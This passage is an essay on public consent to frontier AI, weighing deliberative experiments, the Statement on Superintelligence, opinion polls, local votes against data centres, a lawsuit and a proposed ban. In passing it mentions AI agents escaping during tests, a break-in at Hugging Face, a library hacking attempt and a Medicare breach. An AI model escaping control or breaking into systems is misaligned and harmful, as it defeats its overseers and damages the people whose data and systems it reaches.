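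A fair process matters because people will never agree on every value. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, chosen by a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. By that standard, the 2023 experiment did reasonably well on its narrow question. Every participant could propose rules and vote, and the researchers published their data and their more debatable decisions.

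Suppose the company behind Heron repeated the process and 95% of participants approved of Heron's rules. The company could fairly say that people liked the rules, but not that they wanted Heron or accepted the risk of its agents escaping during a test. Someone who wished Heron didn't exist would still have good reason to vote for rules that made it honest.

### "Strong public buy-in"

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

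In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". The institute says more than 15,000 people signed the call on the first day. Nolan (2025) names some of the better-known signatories in the headline, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*.

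The statement's second condition is unusual because it would let the public refuse a superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it was safe. Most safeguards for frontier AI leave experts to decide whether a system is safe enough. The condition seems defensible, because a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still put most people out of work, and scientists have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should want that.

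But the statement doesn't specify who counts as the public, how much support is "strong" or who would decide whether the condition had been met. "Buy-in" also sounds closer to acceptance, which a company might win with a good advertising campaign, than to acceptability.

### What the polls measured

The Future of Life Institute ran a poll alongside its statement, and a commenter quoted the results under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey the following June. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports one by Bowling Green State University in Ohio.

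| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | Developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe | 64% against |
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | Fast, unregulated development, as at present | 5% in favour |
| Anthropic, November and December 2025 | Government involvement in developing and regulating AI | 71% in favour |
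| Anthropic, November and December 2025 | The three best ways to make AI benefit humanity | 27% included slowing development for safety |
| Wall Street Journal, cited October 2026 | A pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63% in favour |
| Bowling Green State University, October 2026 | A temporary ban on new data centres | 71% of Ohioans in favour |

Anthropic gives the fullest account of its polling method. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel, then weighted the answers to match the US population. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points.

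Differences in the questions help explain the gap between Anthropic's 27% and the Wall Street Journal's 63%. Anthropic made people choose three priorities from a list, and 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm. Someone could support a pause and still choose three other measures. The Journal's question, as Austin paraphrases it, combines AI development with data centres, so the 63% may include people who mainly object to the data centres. Opinion may also have changed, since Anthropic finished its survey seven months before the Hugging Face incident.

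The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure comes closest to the subject of the statement, but it mostly measures demand for safety. The second condition is about how many people would agree to superintelligence once scientists considered it safe, and none of these polls included that question.

A better test would ask that question directly of people who had heard the arguments on both sides, then ask them again later to see whether their answers had changed. It would also need a pass mark set beforehand. The 2023 score for group-aware consensus would be a poor choice, because it gets stricter as the number of groups grows. If 90% of people in each of ten countries said yes, the score would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. To reach the old cut-off of 0.72, every country would need about 97% support. A majority in each country would be a more realistic requirement.

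### The votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states. Trapnell reports that voters chose restrictions or bans in every case but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and Granville and Urbana banned all data centres.

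The voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds anger about pollution. In Texas, where data centres weren't directly on the ballot but featured in many campaigns, an organiser told Ruddock that rural residents resented the state giving billions to data centres while their schools closed.

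These results are good evidence that people in those towns didn't want to host the buildings, because a vote, unlike a poll, has consequences, and the residents were giving up possible jobs and tax revenue. According to Ruddock, groups linked to the AI industry had also spent heavily in the elections, with little effect.

The results are much weaker evidence about AI itself. A person can use a chatbot every day and still vote against a noisy data centre next door. The towns weren't a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already care about the issue. Some of the measures were advisory. A company that can't build in Granville may also be able to build elsewhere and train the same model there.

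One of the measures could be a useful model for consent. A community in Wisconsin will now require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Residents can approve or reject each large project before construction begins. They also know a good deal about the matter, since they pay the electricity bills and will live beside the building. A similar vote on a training run would be harder to hold, because the possible harm has no obvious boundary and the company may not know what the model will be able to do.

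### A lawsuit and a bill

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The non-profits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state's attorney general is also using against OpenAI. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists incidents including the Hugging Face break-in and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

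According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No court had ruled on the allegations when the site reported them, a day after they were made.

The suit is evidence of organised opposition, but four organisations can't speak for the whole public. A judge will consider whether the companies have broken the law, not whether people have consented. A loss for the non-profits therefore wouldn't mean that the public accepts the risk, and a win would protect people from conduct the court found unlawful, regardless of what the majority thinks of AI.

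In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that Congress ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Part of that definition is broad enough that someone could argue it covers existing models.

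The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, a much stronger power than California has under SB 53. A company that broke the ban could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats have since won control, which should improve its chances, though President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

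For now, the bill is evidence only of what its sponsors and supporters want. If Congress passed it, that would be stronger evidence of public refusal than any poll, because voters can remove the legislators who voted for it. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill contains no condition for lifting the ban, so Congress would have to pass another law if the public changed its mind.

### Why ask for consent?

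The main argument for public consent is that frontier AI creates risks people can't avoid. Under the EU's AI Act, a patient can refuse to take part in a test of triage software, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. *The perpetual technological cage*, by a signatory of the statement, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

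Austin objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private, without political accountability. Americans seem uncomfortable with that too. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology, and only 20% trusted the federal government. More people trusted independent experts (43%) than any other group. People may want someone other than the companies to decide without wanting to decide everything themselves.

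Society didn't vote on whether to build the internet, and requiring consent for every invention would block many useful ones. Delay also harms the people an invention would have helped. Almost half of the people in Anthropic's survey put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. The case for consent is therefore much stronger for superintelligence, where a mistake might be irreversible, than for an ordinary new model.

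### Can the public judge?

Many people know little about AI, which makes it harder to consult them about it. In early trials of the 2023 experiment, which had no screening questions, some participants were confused and submitted statements that had nothing to do with chatbots. The researchers then admitted only people who already knew something about AI. This improved the suggestions but excluded people whom AI may affect just as much.

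Knowing more about AI might change people's answers. In Anthropic's survey, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day for both work and personal life were markedly less likely to want companies to slow down or stop. These people tend to be young, male and enthusiastic about technology, so their experience of AI may not be the cause. But they supported government involvement about as much as everyone else did (74% compared with 71%), so the demand for oversight doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the technology.

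People don't need to understand reinforcement learning to decide how much risk they will tolerate. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will escape, and the public can decide whether the benefits justify that risk, but only if people hear about both. OpenAI's participants ranked the responses to each prompt without having to weigh one principle against another. Huang and colleagues think that letting participants discuss the issues could have produced a more considered result.

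### Who is in the room, and who invited them?

Who gets left out of a 1,000-person panel is a more serious problem than the panel's size, which is large enough for many purposes. Huang and colleagues couldn't balance their sample by race because their recruiter didn't track it. OpenAI's participants had to read English, which excluded most people in several of the countries where it recruited. Organisers could fix much of this with translation, better recruitment and some teaching at the start.

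Company influence is harder to remove. A developer that runs its own consultation can choose the participants, the questions and which answers to act on, then present the result as public support. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts think both companies are seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic's announcement of its survey results also promotes its policy proposals, though this doesn't make the figures wrong, and the 15% figure is unflattering to the company.

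Campaigners have interests too. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and ran the poll that supported it. An independent body could ask fairer questions, especially if companies and campaigners had to agree on the wording in advance. It would have more influence if developers promised to publish their reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

### Harm across borders

The 1,002 participants in the 2023 experiment and the voters in November were all American, but AI also affects people in other countries. Australians had no say in the OpenAI test that led to the Medicare breach. If Americans consented to superintelligence, they would be accepting its risks on behalf of everyone else, and their refusal might not stop a company in another country from building it.

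In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang compare the second problem to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Each would rather share the stag, but may settle for a hare if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead over a rival. On this view, the United States and China could both prefer to slow down and still keep racing because neither trusts the other.

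Landemore and Tang think the two sides need a way to verify each other's behaviour and a witness that both find credible. Evaluators hired by the companies can't be that witness, so Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign started by several civil-society groups, also calls for citizens to deliberate as part of international AI governance.

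An assembly would give people outside the United States and China a voice they currently lack. Its members could also hear evidence and change their minds, which is difficult in a poll. But it couldn't stop a training run unless governments or companies agreed to follow its decision. The comparison with a stag hunt may also be too hopeful, because it holds only if each side prefers a shared slowdown to a lead. If one government thinks being first is worth the danger, better information about its rival won't persuade it to wait.
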